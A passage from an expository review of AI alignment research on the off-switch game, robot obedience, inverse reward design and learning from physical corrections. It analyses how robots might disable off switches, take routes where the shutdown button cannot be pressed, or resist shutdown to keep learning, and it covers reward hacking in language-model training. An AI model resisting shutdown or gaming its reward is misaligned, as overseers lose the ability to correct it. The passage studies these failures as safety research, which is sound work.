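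A robot that is certain about U defers only to a person who never errs. Refusing to defer is sometimes right, as in Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' example of a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool, which should not give the toddler an off switch. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) allows for such cases by defining the problem relative to circumstances, so designers can require a machine to accept shutdown requests in some situations and not others.

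For a robot whose belief about U is a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², Hadfield-Menell and colleagues derived its incentive to wait:

Δ = σ²·E[π′(U)] − |μ|·Pr(C)

Here π(U) is the probability that the person allows an action of value U, π′ is the slope of π, and C is the event that she overrules the robot's best guess. The first term is what the robot gains because her choices depend on U, and it grows with the robot's uncertainty. The second is what the robot would lose if she overruled it at random.

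In simulations where a robot received a noisy reading of a customer's preferences, making it extremely uncertain strengthened its incentive to wait but also made it less useful. The robot produced the most value when its uncertainty matched what Bayes' rule implied. Adding uncertainty did more damage when the robot had many actions to choose from, because it then had more trouble picking one worth proposing.

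### People make different kinds of mistakes

Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017) objected in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game* that the original analysis was not fully game-theoretic, because game theory assumes rational players and the human in the game makes mistakes. They replaced the human with a rational player who sometimes has the opposite preferences, which produces the same behavior as making mistakes when there are only two choices. This also let them drop the normal distribution and the noisily rational formula, both of which they considered unrealistic.

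Their robot needs only five numbers: the probability that the action is good, its average value if good and if bad, and the probability that the person chooses correctly in each case. It should wait if the harm she would prevent is greater, on average, than the benefit she would block. (One term of their printed theorem contains the wrong probability, but the last line of the proof is correct.)

This means the robot's choice should depend on the stakes as well as its confidence. Suppose the robot is 95% sure that an action is worth +10, and the owner blocks 20% of good actions and 90% of bad ones. If a bad action is worth −10, she prevents an average loss of 0.45 but blocks an average gain of 1.9, so the robot should act. If a bad action is worth −100, she prevents an average loss of 4.5, so a robot that recognizes how bad the outcome could be should defer to her, even though it is still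 95% sure the action is good.

In *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) found it odd to represent a fallible person as someone who wants the worst outcome. They also pointed out that Wängberg's robot never learns what the person wants. In their version, the person first tells the robot which of several options she prefers, such as risottos with different amounts of butter, and the robot fits a statistical model to her answers. She makes mistakes mainly when two options are nearly equal to her. They again found that the robot leaves the switch alone only if it is uncertain about her preferences.

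### The cost of always obeying

Telling a robot to switch off is one kind of order. In *Should Robots be Obedient?* (2017), Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues considered a robot that receives a long series of orders and can disobey any of them. They compared a robot that always obeys with one that infers the person's preferences from her orders and does what it thinks she would want.

They proved that the second robot does better on average than the obedient one if its model is correct and the person sometimes gives bad orders. The obedient robot carries out all of her mistaken orders, while the second robot can use her earlier orders to recognize a mistake. The best robot obeys every order only if she is perfectly rational. The more mistakes she makes, the more the robot can eventually gain from disobeying her, but it also learns her preferences more slowly.

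The result changes when the robot's model is wrong. Milli and colleagues simulated robots whose models either left out features that mattered to the person or included irrelevant ones. Robots with irrelevant features obeyed more than necessary but still did better than if they had followed every order. Robots with missing features obeyed too little, and some did worse than if they had always obeyed. For instance, a gardening robot whose model leaves out nesting birds might think that an order to leave the hedge alone in May was a mistake.

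The robot's behavior also depends on how it estimates the person's preferences. If it picks the preferences that make her orders most likely, it follows her first order as long as some set of preferences would make that order the best one. Its actions also stay the same if it is wrong about how often she errs. The theoretically optimal estimate, which averages over all possible preferences, has neither property.

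Milli and colleagues used the first property to build a warning system. The robot obeys its first ten orders and checks how many it would have followed if each had been the first. If it would have refused many, its model probably lacks something, so it keeps obeying. In the simulations, this improved the results of robots whose models lacked features and did not worsen the others' results. The researchers concluded that robots should eventually decide for themselves when to obey, but that for now designers should make them err on the side of obedience.

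### When the robot's model is wrong

Carey (2017) showed in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* how a small programming error can defeat the approach. His robot can choose a safe option worth 1 or a risky one worth 2 − 52θ, where θ is equally likely to be 0 or 1 and only the person knows which. In 10% of cases, a programmer has typed a plus sign instead of the minus, so the robot calculates 2 + 52θ. It is still uncertain about θ and still learns from what the person tells it. But it now values the risky option at more than 1 whether θ is 0 or 1, so nothing she can tell it about θ will change its choice.

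If θ is 1, which happens in 5% of cases, the person loses 50. This adds 2.5 to her average loss, which outweighs everything else, since no outcome gives her more than 2. An off switch doesn't help, because the faulty robot doesn't respond to it.

Carey then made the robot shut down on command regardless of its calculations. The person can now order the safe option and shut the robot down if it disobeys, which earns her 0.9 on average. But if the robot can reach the risky option by a route where she can't press the button, it takes that route. Designers could try to remove this incentive by giving the robot as much reward for shutting down as it expects from continuing. In Carey's example, this works if the detour slightly reduces the robot's reward, but not if the detour slightly increases it.

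The warning system of Milli and colleagues can fail in a similar way. If the robot's model treats two different actions as the same, the robot will appear to predict every order perfectly but always carry out the worse action. Carey wanted the off switch to depend on a small module that engineers could verify, attached to a system with no incentive to remove it. He thought researchers could describe such a system within CIRL, so his objection was to relying on uncertainty as the only safeguard, not to assistance games in general.

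### Fully updated deference

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledged a different limitation in their original paper. In their game, the robot can learn about U only from the person's decision about the switch. If it had another source of information, it might disable the switch, learn what it needed, and then decide for itself.

In the apple-tree example, waiting is worth 6 − 10ε. If the robot can learn the sign of U by watching the owner without losing any value, disabling the switch and then deciding is worth 6, so the robot prefers to disable the switch if there is any chance the owner will make a mistake. The owner also gets 6 on average, provided the robot has learned her actual preferences.

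*The problem of fully updated deference*, an essay from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), considers what happens if a robot's initial beliefs and rules for interpreting evidence lead it to the wrong goal even after it has seen everything it can. A capable robot would expect to finish learning later, so it would resist being shut down now. Designers can't solve this by making the robot believe that human behavior reveals nothing more about its goal, because then it would have no reason to defer to people.

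Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) published an exchange about this between Russell and Eliezer Yudkowsky of MIRI. Russell replied that the problem would arise only if the robot started out assigning zero probability to what people actually want, which good designers would avoid. He added that if the closest goal it could learn were only slightly wrong, people might still get 99.9% of the possible value, probably far more than they could achieve unaided. He also argued that continuing to observe is an action, so the robot would ask permission to do it unless observing was certain to be harmless.

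Yudkowsky answered that a robot stops deferring when it expects no more useful evidence, even if it is still uncertain. He thought that every learning rule anyone then knew how to write down would end up far from human values. The two sides disagreed mainly about whether the robot could acquire a wrong model that no evidence would correct.

Carey's example of a sign error involves such a model, and the missing features in Milli's simulations are a less extreme case. Both cases make it hard to accept Russell's first reply as a general guarantee. His second is reasonable if a small error in the goal leads to a small loss, but in Carey's example one wrong sign turns a gain into a loss of 50. Neither example shows that Yudkowsky was right to believe large errors are likely in practice.

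### When each side knows something different

The original game also assumes that the person knows everything relevant that the robot knows. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024), a CHAI paper that Russell again co-wrote, drops this assumption. It finds that even a robot with the right goal and a perfectly rational owner may do best by not asking.

In their main example, a person wants to delete some files. She knows whether her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and the assistant knows whether the code for deleting them is legacy or modern. All four combinations are equally likely, and running the code has these payoffs:

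| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks before running code, the user learns nothing about the code from being asked. Her best policy is to allow it on version 2.0 and refuse it on version 1.0, for an average payoff of 1. They do better if the assistant runs legacy code without asking and asks only about modern code. She then knows that any code she is asked about is modern, so she can refuse it on version 1.0, where it would crash the computer. The average payoff rises to 1.75, even though the assistant sometimes runs legacy code that fails on version 2.0.

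Giving the person more information can make the assistant defer less. In another variant with three operating systems, the assistant always asks when she can see only the first digit of the version number. When she sees the whole number, it asks about just one of the two types of code, and the average payoff rises from 1 to 4/3. Letting the assistant send a few more messages can also make it ask less often, but if it can tell her everything it knows, always deferring is again an optimal policy.

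Garber and colleagues built these examples to prove that such cases exist, but left open how common they are. Their model, like the original, assumes that asking carries no penalty. They credit Rachel Freedman and Adam Gleave with showing in 2022 that the main results depend on this assumption. For a robot that is 95% sure about the apple tree, even a perfect answer is worth only 0.5, so it would skip the question if the penalty for asking were larger than that.

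Garber and colleagues were concerned that a written payoff may leave out some of what the person wants. If it does, she may need the chance to intervene precisely when the assistant calculates that she doesn't. So although the file-deletion assistant maximizes the shared payoff, that may not be enough to show it is behaving well.

Some later researchers have looked for a source of deference other than uncertainty. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) builds on this game but ranks several objectives in strict order, so that success at a task can't compensate for disabling the off switch. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) proposes a way to convert an existing goal into one that gives a machine no reason to prevent or cause its own shutdown. These approaches are closer to what Carey wanted, although designers still have to implement them correctly.

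### What robotics contributed

The off-switch game is weak evidence that combining robotics and alignment produced something new. The question came from Omohundro, Soares and Russell, and the main theorem applies the concept of the value of information. Abbeel and Dragan were co-authors, but the paper cites no robotics research and reports no experiment with a robot or a human participant. Milli and colleagues state in a footnote that they use "robot" for any autonomous system. Wängberg's group and Carey extended and criticized the work using game theory and simple decision problems, and didn't need a robotics lab to do so.

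The paper on obedience is more clearly connected to shared control. Milli and colleagues relate it to Dragan's earlier work on the subject, and to later work by Shervin Javdani and colleagues that treated the user's goal as the hidden part of a POMDP. Those systems assume that the robot should help by acting on what it infers about the goal. Milli and colleagues asked when the robot should stop relying on its inference and obey, and their warning system is one answer. Dragan's experience may have helped them see the connection, but the published work doesn't show who contributed the idea.

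Alignment research may also have had some influence on robotics. *When Robots Say No* (2025), which presents a benchmark for robots that refuse orders, cites the obedience paper.

Human-robot interaction researchers could have contributed more by measuring how often people wrongly stop a useful action or allow a harmful one, since whether a robot should defer depends on both rates. A lab could estimate them by having participants supervise a robot that sometimes makes mistakes. The Berkeley researchers instead chose the error rates themselves. In separate work, they studied people physically correcting a robot, which is a milder intervention than switching it off.

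## Inverse reward design, which treats a written goal as evidence

In the off-switch game, a robot defers to people because it is uncertain about what they want, but the theorem assumes that uncertainty. In practice, a designer usually writes one reward function and the robot treats it as exact, which leaves no uncertainty. In *Inverse Reward Design* (2017), Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues proposed restoring it by having the robot treat the written reward as evidence about what its designer wanted in the situations she had in mind, and as very weak evidence about anything else.

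### A reward written for lawns and paths

In Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' main example, an engineer named Alice programs a robot to drive to a target. She expects it to meet grass and dirt, so she trains a system to recognize both and writes a reward for reaching the target quickly and keeping off the grass. Then the robot meets lava, which they chose "for dramatic effect". The recognition system was not trained on lava and classifies it more or less at random. The reward function turns that classification into an arbitrary number, so the robot may drive straight into the lava. The abstract of their conference talk gives a more ordinary example, a car that drives too fast on snow because its designers thought only of clean roads.

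Alice's mistake produces a negative side effect because she left out something that mattered. The approach is also meant to prevent reward hacking, in which a machine collects reward in a way that defeats the purpose, as when a vacuum cleaner ejects its dust so that it can pick the dust up again. In both cases, the reward the designer wrote (the proxy) leads to good behavior where she tested it and bad behavior elsewhere. In his thesis, Hadfield-Menell gives general conditions under which optimizing any fixed, incomplete version of a person's preferences leads to arbitrarily large losses for that person.

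Alice tested her robot only where there was no lava. In those tests, a reward that penalized lava would have produced the same behavior as the one she wrote, so the robot should consider the two equally likely. Fisac's pragmatic robot interpreted a person's actions in a similar way, and inverse reward design extends the method to the reward function.

### From one reward to many possible ones

In 2010 Satinder Singh, later one of the center's collaborators at Michigan, and two colleagues defined the reward design problem, in which a designer has to choose a reward function for an agent so that the agent's behavior scores well by the designer's true standard. Singh was interested in agents with limited abilities, which sometimes do better with a reward that differs from the true one. The Berkeley group assumed instead that the designer has limited abilities, and worked backward from her choice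 to infer her true standard.

Let w̃ be the weights that Alice writes, w\* the weights that express what she really wants, and M̃ the training world she has in mind. The robot assumes that

P(w̃ | w\*, M̃) ∝ exp(β · E[w\*·φ(ξ)])

Here ξ is the path the robot takes in the training world when it follows w̃, and φ(ξ) gives the feature totals along that path. This is the noisily rational formula again, where the action is writing a reward function and β is Alice's skill at it. She is likely to write a proxy that leads to good behavior by her true standard. Two proxies that produce the same behavior in training are therefore equally likely, even if their numbers are very different.

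Bayes' rule then gives the robot's belief about what she wants:

P(w\* = w | w̃, M̃) ∝ P(w) · exp(β · w·φ̃) / Z(w)

P(w) is the robot's initial belief, and φ̃ gives the average feature totals that Alice's proxy produces in training. The robot uses her numbers only to calculate φ̃.

Z(w) is hard to compute. It adds up exp(β · w·φ) over every reward function that Alice could have written, using the feature totals that each would have produced. It measures how well she could have done if w were her true preferences. Because it differs from one w to another, leaving it out would make the robot favor any w that assigns a high reward to everything. But the sum covers infinitely many reward functions, and the robot has to solve a planning problem for each one to find the resulting behavior. Statisticians call a distribution with such a term doubly intractable.

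Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tried two approximations. The first draws a limited sample of reward functions, plans for each, and adds up the results. The second replaces the sum over reward functions with a sum over paths, which is easier to compute and comes from a standard version of IRL that Brian Ziebart and colleagues published in 2008. With this shortcut, the robot works out how it would behave in training under Alice's proxy, then runs ordinary IRL as if she had demonstrated that behavior β times. A higher β means the robot assumes Alice is better at writing rewards.

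### Lava on the shortest path

Suppose that the robot loses 1 point per step and that Alice's proxy gives lava a weight of 0. The robot starts out believing that the true weight is −10, 0 or +10, each with probability one third. Since the training world has no lava, each path's total there is the same under all three hypotheses, and so is Z. The robot's belief about lava therefore doesn't change.

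The robot now has to choose between a four-step path that crosses one lava cell and a six-step detour that avoids it, and its choice depends on how it plans.

| How the robot plans | Value of short path | Value of detour | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes the proxy literally | −4 | −6 | Short path |
| Is uncertain and uses the average weight | −4 | −6 | Short path |
| Is uncertain and assumes the worst weight | −14 | −6 | Detour |

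The short path is worth −14, −4 or +6, depending on the weight, and the average is −4. A robot that maximizes its average reward therefore behaves like one that never considered lava. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that this is true in general, because planning for the average over a set of weights is the same as planning with the average weight. To avoid the lava, the robot must be both uncertain about the weight and averse to risk. Risk aversion alone isn't enough, because if the robot is certain that the lava weight is 0, its worst case for the short path is still −4, so it drives through.

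Given the robot's beliefs, the detour loses 2 points on average. Taking it is still reasonable if a disaster would hurt Alice more than a windfall would please her. If unfamiliar things are more often bad than good, designers could put this into the initial belief instead. The averaging robot would then also take the detour if a weight of −10 were more than 20 percentage points more likely than +10. A conference reviewer of *Inverse Reward Design* asked how to choose the initial belief, and there is probably no general answer.

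To plan for the worst case, the robot also needs a reference point. If it measures every path relative to the short one, the short path is always worth 0, while the detour is worth +8, −2 or −12. The detour now has the worse worst case, so the robot drives through the lava even though its beliefs haven't changed. In a preliminary comparison of three reference points, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues got the best results by measuring paths against the robot's average behavior in training. There was no lava in training, so with this reference point the robot in the example takes the detour.

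They also found it better to assume the worst separately at each step than for the path as a whole. The robot works with a limited number of sampled sets of weights, and any one set is unlikely to contain the worst value for every kind of terrain.

### Tests in Lavaland

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested the method in simulation on grid maps they named Lavaland. The training maps were 70% dirt and 30% grass, and the test maps were 66.5% dirt, 28.5% grass and 5% lava. They compared robots that used inverse reward design with one that took the proxy literally, and measured the share of runs in which each robot entered lava.

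The simplest of the four conditions tested for side effects. The robot could recognize every terrain, including lava, but the training maps didn't show how lava should count. In the reward-hacking condition, the robot had two sensors that always agreed in training. On the test maps, one sensor read lava as grass and the other read it as the target. Nothing in training could show which sensor Alice meant the robot to rely on, so a cautious robot heads for a target that both sensors recognize.

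The other two conditions were more realistic because the robot had no feature for lava. Each terrain produced noisy readings in 50 dimensions. In one condition, the researchers fitted a linear reward to 1,000 sample readings from grass, dirt and targets, with values of +1 for a target, +0.1 for dirt and −0.2 for grass. In the other, a classifier first sorted each reading into one of the three known terrains, and the reward depended on the classifier's output.

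Inverse reward design reduced the share of runs that entered lava in both simple conditions, and the results with raw readings were similar. All the methods did considerably worse with the classifier, which had no category for lava and so was fairly likely to label at least one lava cell as a target. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues gave these shares only in a bar chart, with a scale up to 40% for the simple conditions and 80% for the others. They did not explain the error bars, although a reviewer had asked about them.

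Another reviewer of *Inverse Reward Design* described the test problems as "simple toy MDPs" and wanted to see a real problem in which a person supplied the reward. The criticism is fair, because the researchers chose the proxy at random in the two simple conditions. Those results show that the inference works if designers behave as the model assumes, without testing whether real designers do.

### Pots of gold and other limits

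A robot that avoids whatever its designer didn't foresee will also avoid good things. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues gave the example of a giant pot of gold. In the lava example, if the true weight is +10, the short path is worth +6 and the cautious robot loses 12 points by going around.

They expected asking the designer to be a better use of the robot's uncertainty. With the same numbers, a robot that can learn the weight before it chooses earns −6, −4 or +6, an average of about −1.3. The averaging robot gets −4 and the cautious one −6. Asking is therefore worth up to 2.7 points even to a risk-neutral robot.

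The method also assumes that the true reward is a weighted sum of features the robot has. If the robot described terrain only by its red, green and blue values, probably no weighted sum of the three would come close to what Alice wants, so the method could not infer it. Milli's simulations of obedient robots had the same problem when the robot's model lacked a feature. The method is also slow in complex environments because it has to solve a planning problem for each candidate reward.

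Finally, the simple model of the designer treats her errors as random, whereas real designers may make the same kind of mistake repeatedly. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues planned to study such systematic errors. They hadn't tested any human designers, so they also planned to run experiments with people.

### A separate reward for each room

The experiments with people came a year later, in *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* by Ratner, Hadfield-Menell and Dragan (2018). They had a different purpose, which was to make rewards easier to write. A roboticist typically tunes one reward function until it works in a set of training environments, but a change that fixes the robot's behavior in one environment often breaks it in another. With their method, the designer writes a separate reward for each environment, and inverse reward design combines them.

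Suppose a robot arm has to keep away from a vase. In a spacious room it behaves well if the penalty for getting close is above 2, and in a cramped one if the penalty is below 5. A designer who considers one room at a time might write 10 for the spacious room and 1 for the cramped one. The average, 5.5, fails in the cramped room. Inverse reward design infers from the behavior each number produced that the true penalty is probably between 2 and 5.

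Ratner and colleagues tested this with 30 people on a grid world and 60 people on a simulated Jaco, a robot arm with seven joints. For the arm, participants used sliders to set four weights, for distance from a person's head, the person's torso, a vase and a table. Everyone tried both methods. Across the two studies, participants took 51.4% less time on average when they designed separate rewards, and rated the process 84.6% easier to use. Separate rewards also led to 69.8% lower regret in new environments, where regret is the amount of true reward the robot loses compared with the best possible behavior.

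Some of this benefit might have come from the inference rather than from dividing up the task, so Ratner and colleagues also applied inverse reward design to the single rewards that people wrote for all the environments together. This reduced regret in the grid world, which is direct evidence that the inference works on rewards written by real people, though separate rewards still did better.

In three further grid-world studies, each with 80 participants, they tested when separate design helps. It worked best when each environment contained three or four of the five terrain types, and made little difference when each contained two or all five. It saved a significant amount of time with five environments, but not with three, seven or nine.

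These studies support only part of the original proposal. Participants saw the path the robot was supposed to take and tried to reproduce it, so they never had to work out what they wanted. The studies also didn't test the cautious planning that kept robots out of the lava, because the robot planned with the average weights.

The two fields' contributions are easier to separate here than in the 2017 paper, which uses "robot" for any artificial agent. Ratner and colleagues took the inference from alignment research. Robotics provided the practical problem, the arm and the motion planner, which Abbeel and Goldberg had helped develop. Hadfield-Menell and Dragan worked on both papers. The idea from alignment made a routine robotics task easier, and robotics research supplied the human data that the idea had lacked.

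### Asking about flights nobody would choose

In *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018), Mindermann, Shah and colleagues took up the suggestion that the robot should ask questions. In their example, Alice is designing an assistant that buys plane tickets. She would pay $5 to avoid a layover and $3 to avoid an overnight flight. She adjusts the reward until the assistant picks the right ticket from a sample list, a nonstop flight for $7. Because the assistant never wrongly picks an overnight flight during testing, she forgets to penalize them, and it later buys one.

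Ordinary inverse reward design can't fix this. With it, the assistant can infer that the $7 flight was the best on the list, but not how Alice feels about overnight flights. The assistant needs to know how she ranks the options she would reject, so it offers her two reward functions, one that would lead it to book a $6 overnight flight and one that would lead it to an $8 daytime flight. She prefers the second, and the assistant infers that she would pay at least $2 more to avoid flying overnight.

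A perfectly reliable designer who picks the best of three candidate rewards gives one of three possible answers, but comparing them in pairs can reveal her full ranking, which is one of six. Learning from small questions also takes less computation, because Z now sums over only the few reward functions in the question.

Mindermann and colleagues had the computer choose the questions expected to reveal the most about the true reward. It avoided questions that Alice would find hard to answer, since a near-random choice reveals little. They tested the method on lists of 100 flights with 20 features each and on a 10 × 10 grid with 20 hot or cold objects. After as few as five answers, even small questions chosen at random led to lower regret than ordinary inverse reward design, and well-chosen questions lowered it further. The method also partly answers the objection about linear rewards, because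 it could learn rewards that depended on interactions between features even though its questions used only simple weighted sums.

However, a simulated person answered all the questions, and her errors matched the model's assumptions exactly. Mindermann and colleagues acknowledged that their method doesn't solve the lava problem. Alice judges each reward function by the behavior it produces in the training world, so if that world has no lava, she can't tell a reward function with a lava weight of −10 from one with a weight of +10. The robot would have to show her a new environment that contained lava, so somebody would have to think of lava first. The researchers hoped to have the system design such environments itself. A later post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *risk averse batch active inverse reward design*, proposes combining questions with cautious planning, which would give the robot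 a safe default in situations the questions didn't cover.

### Proxy rewards for language models

Developers of language models now face Alice's problem. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) describes RLHF as a prominent example of training on a proxy. The proxy is a reward model that developers train on people's judgments. According to a survey, *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), high proxy reward goes along with real quality early in training. As the model moves toward answers unlike those the proxy was built on, superficial features come to dominate the score. These unfamiliar answers correspond to the lava in Alice's example.

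Even so, few researchers seem to have used inverse reward design for this purpose in 2025 or 2026. Related work tends to improve the proxy or limit the damage it does. *Chasing the Tail* (2025) finds that errors among the highest-scoring answers do most of the harm, and concludes that a reward model can guide training well if it ranks those answers accurately. This approach improves the proxy but doesn't treat it as evidence about the intended goal.

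*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) comes closer in theory, since it treats the true reward as unknown to the machine. But it assumes that, once the true reward is fixed, the proxy doesn't depend on the environment. Inverse reward design relies on that dependence, because the robot has to know which world Alice had in mind to know where her reward is reliable. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) has more in common with the cautious planner, since it aims to weaken what a system learns from the proxy wherever the proxy is likely to be badly wrong.

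The amount of computation required is one plausible reason for the limited use. To evaluate Z, a robot must work out how it would behave under each reward function the designer might have written. That takes moments on a small grid, but for a language model it could mean a separate training run for each candidate reward. In his interview with Filan (2021), Hadfield-Menell said the theory was a reason to invest heavily in methods for estimating uncertainty, especially uncertainty about what people value.

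## Learning from physical corrections of a robot arm

Inverse reward design extracts information from a reward function that somebody wrote before the robot started work. A person can also correct a robot arm while it works by pushing it. *Learning Robot Objectives from Physical Human Interaction* (Bajcsy, Losey and colleagues, 2017) treated such a push as evidence about what the robot's objective should be. Earlier controllers had treated it as a disturbance to be absorbed safely and then ignored.

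### Why the arm used to go back

In Bajcsy and colleagues' example, a robot is moving a person's coffee mug from a cabinet to a table. It carries the mug so high that the mug would break if dropped, so the person pushes the arm down.

The most common controller for arms that people may touch is impedance control, which makes the motors behave like a spring and a damper attached to the planned path. The motors apply a torque of K(q_planned − q) + B(v_planned − v), where q is the joint positions, v is the joint speeds, and K and B set the stiffness and damping. The arm gives way when she pushes it and returns to its path when she lets go, so she has to hold the mug down all the way to the table. Other controllers stop the arm, let it go limp or share the work of moving it, but they don't correct the robot's model of the task either.

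The robot had chosen the best path for its objective. Bajcsy and colleagues reasoned that if a person had to intervene, the objective was probably wrong. The robot should use the person's push to correct its objective and change how it finishes the current task.

### From a hidden goal to a rule that runs in real time

They began by modeling the problem as a POMDP. The reward is θ·φ − λ‖u_H‖², where φ lists features such as the mug's height, θ gives their weights, and u_H is the force the person applies. The last term lowers the reward when she pushes harder, so the robot can't do well by leaving the work to her. Only she knows θ, and the robot treats her pushes as observations of it. They modeled her as noisily rational, so the probability of a push grows exponentially with the value of the motion it leads to.

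Nobody can solve this POMDP fast enough to control a real arm. The state of a seven-joint arm has 14 dimensions, a position and a speed for each joint, and each unknown weight adds another. The robot also has to respond while the person is still touching it. Bajcsy and colleagues therefore simplified the problem in several steps.

The researchers had the robot plan as if it would learn θ for certain at the next moment. This separates planning from learning, but it also removes any reason for the robot to ask a question or test a guess, because it expects to get the answer anyway. They also had the robot keep only its most probable estimate of θ instead of a full probability distribution. Whenever the estimate changes, a standard optimizer computes the best complete path for the new weights, and impedance control makes the arm follow it.

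That left the problem of interpreting the push. To calculate how likely a push is under some θ, the robot would have to solve a planning problem for that θ, and there are infinitely many to consider. Bajcsy and colleagues had it guess what path the person wanted instead:

ξ_intended = ξ_planned + μA⁻¹U

Here U is her push, μ sets how far the push bends the path, and A sets how the bend spreads. If she presses the mug down halfway along, the neighboring parts of the path also come down, while the two ends stay in place. The robot assumes she chose a path that has a high reward and is not too far from the planned one.

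Computing the probability of that choice exactly would require adding up every path she might have wanted, much like the term Z in inverse reward design. A standard approximation removes the sum. After a first push, the most probable θ is the one that maximizes

θ·[Φ(intended) − Φ(planned)] − ‖θ − θ_old‖²/(2α)

where Φ gives each feature's total along a path. The first term is larger when θ makes the intended path look much better than the planned one. The second keeps θ close to the previous estimate, and α determines how easily the robot changes its mind. Setting the derivative to zero gives the update rule, which the robot applies again at each later push:

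θ ← θ + α[Φ(intended) − Φ(planned)]

A feature's weight goes up if its total is higher on the intended path and down if it is lower. Bajcsy and colleagues pointed out that two existing methods for learning from demonstrated or corrected paths used nearly the same rule. Those methods improved the robot's next attempt at a task, while Bajcsy and colleagues derived the rule as an approximate solution to the POMDP and applied it during a task.

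The simplifications also changed why the robot defers to people. In the off-switch game, a robot defers because it is uncertain about what its owner wants. The arm instead acts on a single estimate of what the person wants, and it gives way when pushed because its controller behaves like a spring.

*Physical Interaction as Communication* (Losey, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2021), a longer journal article by the same four researchers, tested how much the later shortcuts reduced performance. In a simulation with a point moving in a plane, a robot keeping a full probability distribution had a regret of 0.55 on a normalized scale, and one using the fast rule had 0.62. The researchers considered this difference negligible next to the gap between either robot and impedance control. But both robots planned as if they would soon know θ, so the simulation doesn't show what a robot could gain by actively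 looking for information.

They also compared the rule with a simpler one, in which the robot adopts the bent path but does not update θ. With a simulated person who wanted the cup kept away from a laptop, the learning robot followed the right path by itself after four corrections, while the other robot needed more. If a push moves the arm away from one obstacle, the learning robot's new weights will also move it away from a second obstacle farther along.

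### Learning something the person didn't mean

The rule treats every change a push causes as deliberate. Suppose the robot's features are the mug's height and its distance from the person. She pushes the arm down, which lowers the total height along the path from 10 to 7. But an arm with seven joints is awkward to push in a straight line, so it also swings slightly away from her, and the total distance rises from 5 to 6.

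With α = 0.1, the height weight changes by 0.1 × (7 − 10) = −0.3, which is what she wanted. The distance weight changes by 0.1 × (6 − 5) = +0.1, so the robot has also learned to keep the mug farther from her. If she later wants it to hand her the mug, it will stop a little too far away. She can undo the mistake by pulling the arm toward her, but that may disturb the height again.

### Ten people and a cup

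Bajcsy and colleagues tested the method on a JACO2, a commercial arm with seven joints. The ten participants came from the Berkeley community, and all had technical backgrounds. The arm carried a cup in three tasks, each with a flaw for the participant to correct: it tilted the cup, carried it too high above the table, or took it over a laptop. Each person attempted every task twice with the learning robot and twice with ordinary impedance control.

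People put less effort into pushing the learning robot (F = 86.29), spent less time pushing it (F = 75.52), and got a path closer to the correct one (F = 21.85). All three differences were significant at p < 0.0001. The F values imply that, after allowing for practice, the type of robot accounted for about 43% of the remaining variation in effort, 39% in time, and 16% in path quality.

Participants also rated both robots on a seven-point scale, on which higher is better in every row.

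| Survey measure | Impedance control | Learning robot |
|---|---|---|
| Understood what I wanted | 1.70 | 5.10 |
| Needed little correction | 1.25 | 5.10 |
| Worked with me | 1.80 | 4.80 |
| Easy to anticipate | 4.90 | 4.70 |
| Response not surprising | 3.10 | 3.70 |

The differences were significant in the first three rows but not in the last two. One participant said that after a hard push the robot sometimes seemed to "fall into another mode". This matters because a person who doesn't know what the robot has learned can't easily tell whether to correct it again.

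Ten people are enough to detect a difference this large. The tests of effort, time and path quality have 116 degrees of freedom for error, close to the 120 recorded attempts, so they appear to treat attempts by the same person as independent, which would make the p-values too small. But the survey tests have nine degrees of freedom, the correct number for ten people, and the F value for understanding is still 118.56.

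The same sample is too small to establish that the two robots were equally predictable, since it could easily have missed a moderate difference. It also provides little evidence about people without technical training. The comparison also favored learning, because an impedance-controlled robot that starts with the wrong objective always returns to the wrong path.

The tasks were also simple. As in Ratner's experiments on reward design, the researchers chose the correct path and showed it to the participants, so the participants didn't have to work out what they wanted. In each task the robot had only one unknown weight, for the feature that was wrong. A correction couldn't accidentally change what it had learned about another feature, so the study couldn't reveal the problem in the mug example.

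### One feature at a time

The same four researchers took up that problem the next year in a paper that CHAI announced in *Anca Dragan Teaches Robots How to Behave* (2018). They assumed that a person means to change only one feature with each push. The robot works out which feature changed most and updates only that feature's weight. In the mug example, the height changed by 3 and the distance by 1, so the height weight still changes by −0.3 and the distance weight stays the same. The person can correct a different feature with the next push.

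The rule requires all the features to be on comparable scales, so the researchers normalized them. It can also pick the wrong feature. If the push had raised the total distance from 5 to 9, the robot would have changed only the distance weight, by +0.4, and learned nothing about height.

Losey and colleagues first compared the two rules on a simulated person who tended to pull the arm toward herself by accident. She had to correct the robot at an average of 5.24 time steps when it updated every weight and 3.56 when it updated one. With a simulated person who made no errors, the two robots behaved identically.

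They then compared the rules in a study with 12 people, 11 of whom had technical backgrounds. In one task the arm carried a cup too high, and in the other it also held the cup at the wrong angle. When both features were wrong, updating one weight at a time brought the robot's final weights closer to the correct ones than updating all of them at once. When only the height was wrong, the robot that updated one weight at a time was less likely to spoil the already correct angle, but it learned the height less accurately.

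Across both tasks, the weights moved in the wrong direction less often with the new rule, and participants felt they had less to undo. But they didn't use significantly less time or force on their corrections, and the quality of the executed path didn't differ overall. Losey and colleagues suggested that the rule is more useful when there is more to teach. That is plausible, but they compared only two tasks.

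### When the robot lacks the right feature

Both rules assume that the robot can represent what the person is correcting. In *Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces*, Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2018) considered a person who pushes the arm because it is too close to her body. The robot has no feature for that distance. Her push also moves the cup closer to the table, which the robot has a feature for, so it infers that she wants the cup lower.

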